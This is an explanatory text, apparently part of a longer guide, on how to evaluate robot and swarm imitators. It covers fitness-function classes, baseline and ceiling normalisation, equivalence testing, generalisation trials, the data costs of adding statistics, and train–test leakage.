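Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer must know about the solution in advance. For a robot that has to find a light, they might look like this:

| Class | Prior knowledge | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Matching the motor commands of a person who drives to the light |
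| Behavioural | High | Pointing towards the light |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Moving at first, then also avoiding walls, then finding the light |
| Tailored | Moderate | Arriving, plus time spent pointing towards the light |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Arriving, in rooms with more and more walls |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Arriving before a rival |
| Aggregate | Very low | Arriving |

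Behavioural cloning belongs in the top row. That is acceptable when the aim is to copy, because the knowledge comes from the target. A score built from chosen statistics also depends on the designer's opinion about which parts of the behaviour matter, and that opinion may be wrong.

Aggregate functions contain no hints about how to succeed. This makes them good checks but hard to train on, since random controllers may all score zero and leave evolution nothing to select. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) uses this property to study whether e-pucks evolve signalling. The robots earn fitness only for time spent over food, because a bonus for signalling would have made the signal part of the objective. Similarly, a swarm trained to imitate how another swarm's robots move can be checked by counting how many of its own robots end up gathered.

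### Baselines and ceilings

To interpret a score, an engineer needs reference points for poor and good imitation. The low one can come from scoring imitators that obviously don't deserve credit, such as one that stands still, moves at random or repeats its last action. An imitator that drives straight on at constant speed exposed the weakness of displacement error in this way.

Kraus and Kuckling used untrained random networks as their baseline. The trained imitators did worse than the random networks on the task of driving at a steady speed, and only slightly better on the task of spreading out. Without the baseline, readers could have mistaken the spreading-out result for a modest success.

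To set the top of the scale, the engineer scores the target against itself, using separate recordings. Alharthi and colleagues ran a similar check on each metric. They compared 100 pairs of swarms that shared a controller with 100 pairs that had different random controllers, and found smaller distances within the matching pairs. The check is worthwhile but easy to pass, since two random controllers usually differ a lot. It didn't reveal the confusion between random motion and separation.

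With both ends known, a score can be expressed as

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

MVTE, the 2023 winner of Waymo's challenge, scored 0.645. Constant velocity, the baseline, scored 0.287, and the recording, the ceiling, scored 0.722. MVTE therefore covers (0.645 − 0.287) / (0.722 − 0.287), or about 82%, of the distance from baseline to ceiling. Wayformer's most likely path, replanned ten times a second, covers 12%.

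An imitator that reaches the ceiling should still be tested for equivalence, because failing to find a significant difference may only mean that the sample was small, as with the 32 sticklebacks. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the imitator and the original differ by more than a stated margin, and finds them equivalent only if the data rule this out. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* develops such tests for kernel distances.

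### New situations

An imitator may also match the target only when it starts where the recordings start. Agunloye, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024), in *Learning to Imitate Spatial Organization in Multi-robot Systems*, trained three simulated drones to imitate experts at gathering, finding a home position and avoiding obstacles. The experts had learned from a known reward, so the researchers could score the imitators by that reward instead of by the discriminators they trained against. They ran 200 trials from random starting positions and compared the imitators with the experts and with randomly moving drones. The imitators performed about as well as the experts on all three tasks.

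The drones made their decisions on a 10-by-10 grid, so these new starts weren't very far from the old ones. For an animal, a stronger version of the test is to let the imitator interact with live companions, who will create situations nobody planned.

### What extra measurements cost

Each statistic added to the measure makes a match rarer. Of the 64 possible six-step speed sequences, 20 match the histogram of the animal that bolts, but only 2 also match its number of unchanged steps. Methods that fit models by keeping the simulations that match must therefore run many more simulations.

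Measuring relations between statistics takes even more data. A ten-bin histogram of one quantity is easy to fill, but a joint histogram of four such quantities has 10,000 cells. The 27,000 time steps of a zebrafish trial would put an average of 2.7 in each cell.

Long tasks need more recordings too. According to Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, the gap from having only N recordings of T steps scales as T²/N for behavioural cloning and as T/√N for moment matching with a simulator. Ignoring constants, with 400 recordings of 100 steps, the gap is 25 for cloning and 5 for moment matching. The gaps are equal at 10,000 recordings, and cloning has the smaller gap beyond that.

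If an engineer checks 20 independent statistics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfect copy will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Checking many statistics therefore requires looser thresholds or larger samples than checking one.

The most easily overlooked drawback of adding a statistic to the training score is that a good value on it is no longer independent evidence. Kraus and Kuckling warn that they built their final rewards from the same features their discriminator used, so information about the test may have leaked into training. An engineer can also cause leakage by checking a held-out measure of looping, changing the network and checking again, because this optimises the measure by hand.

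*Show me what you want* suggests leaving out some demonstrations and testing on those, as is common in machine learning. For comparisons with methods that need a written objective, it proposes that two experts each write one. The designers would optimise the first, and the second would be used only for testing.
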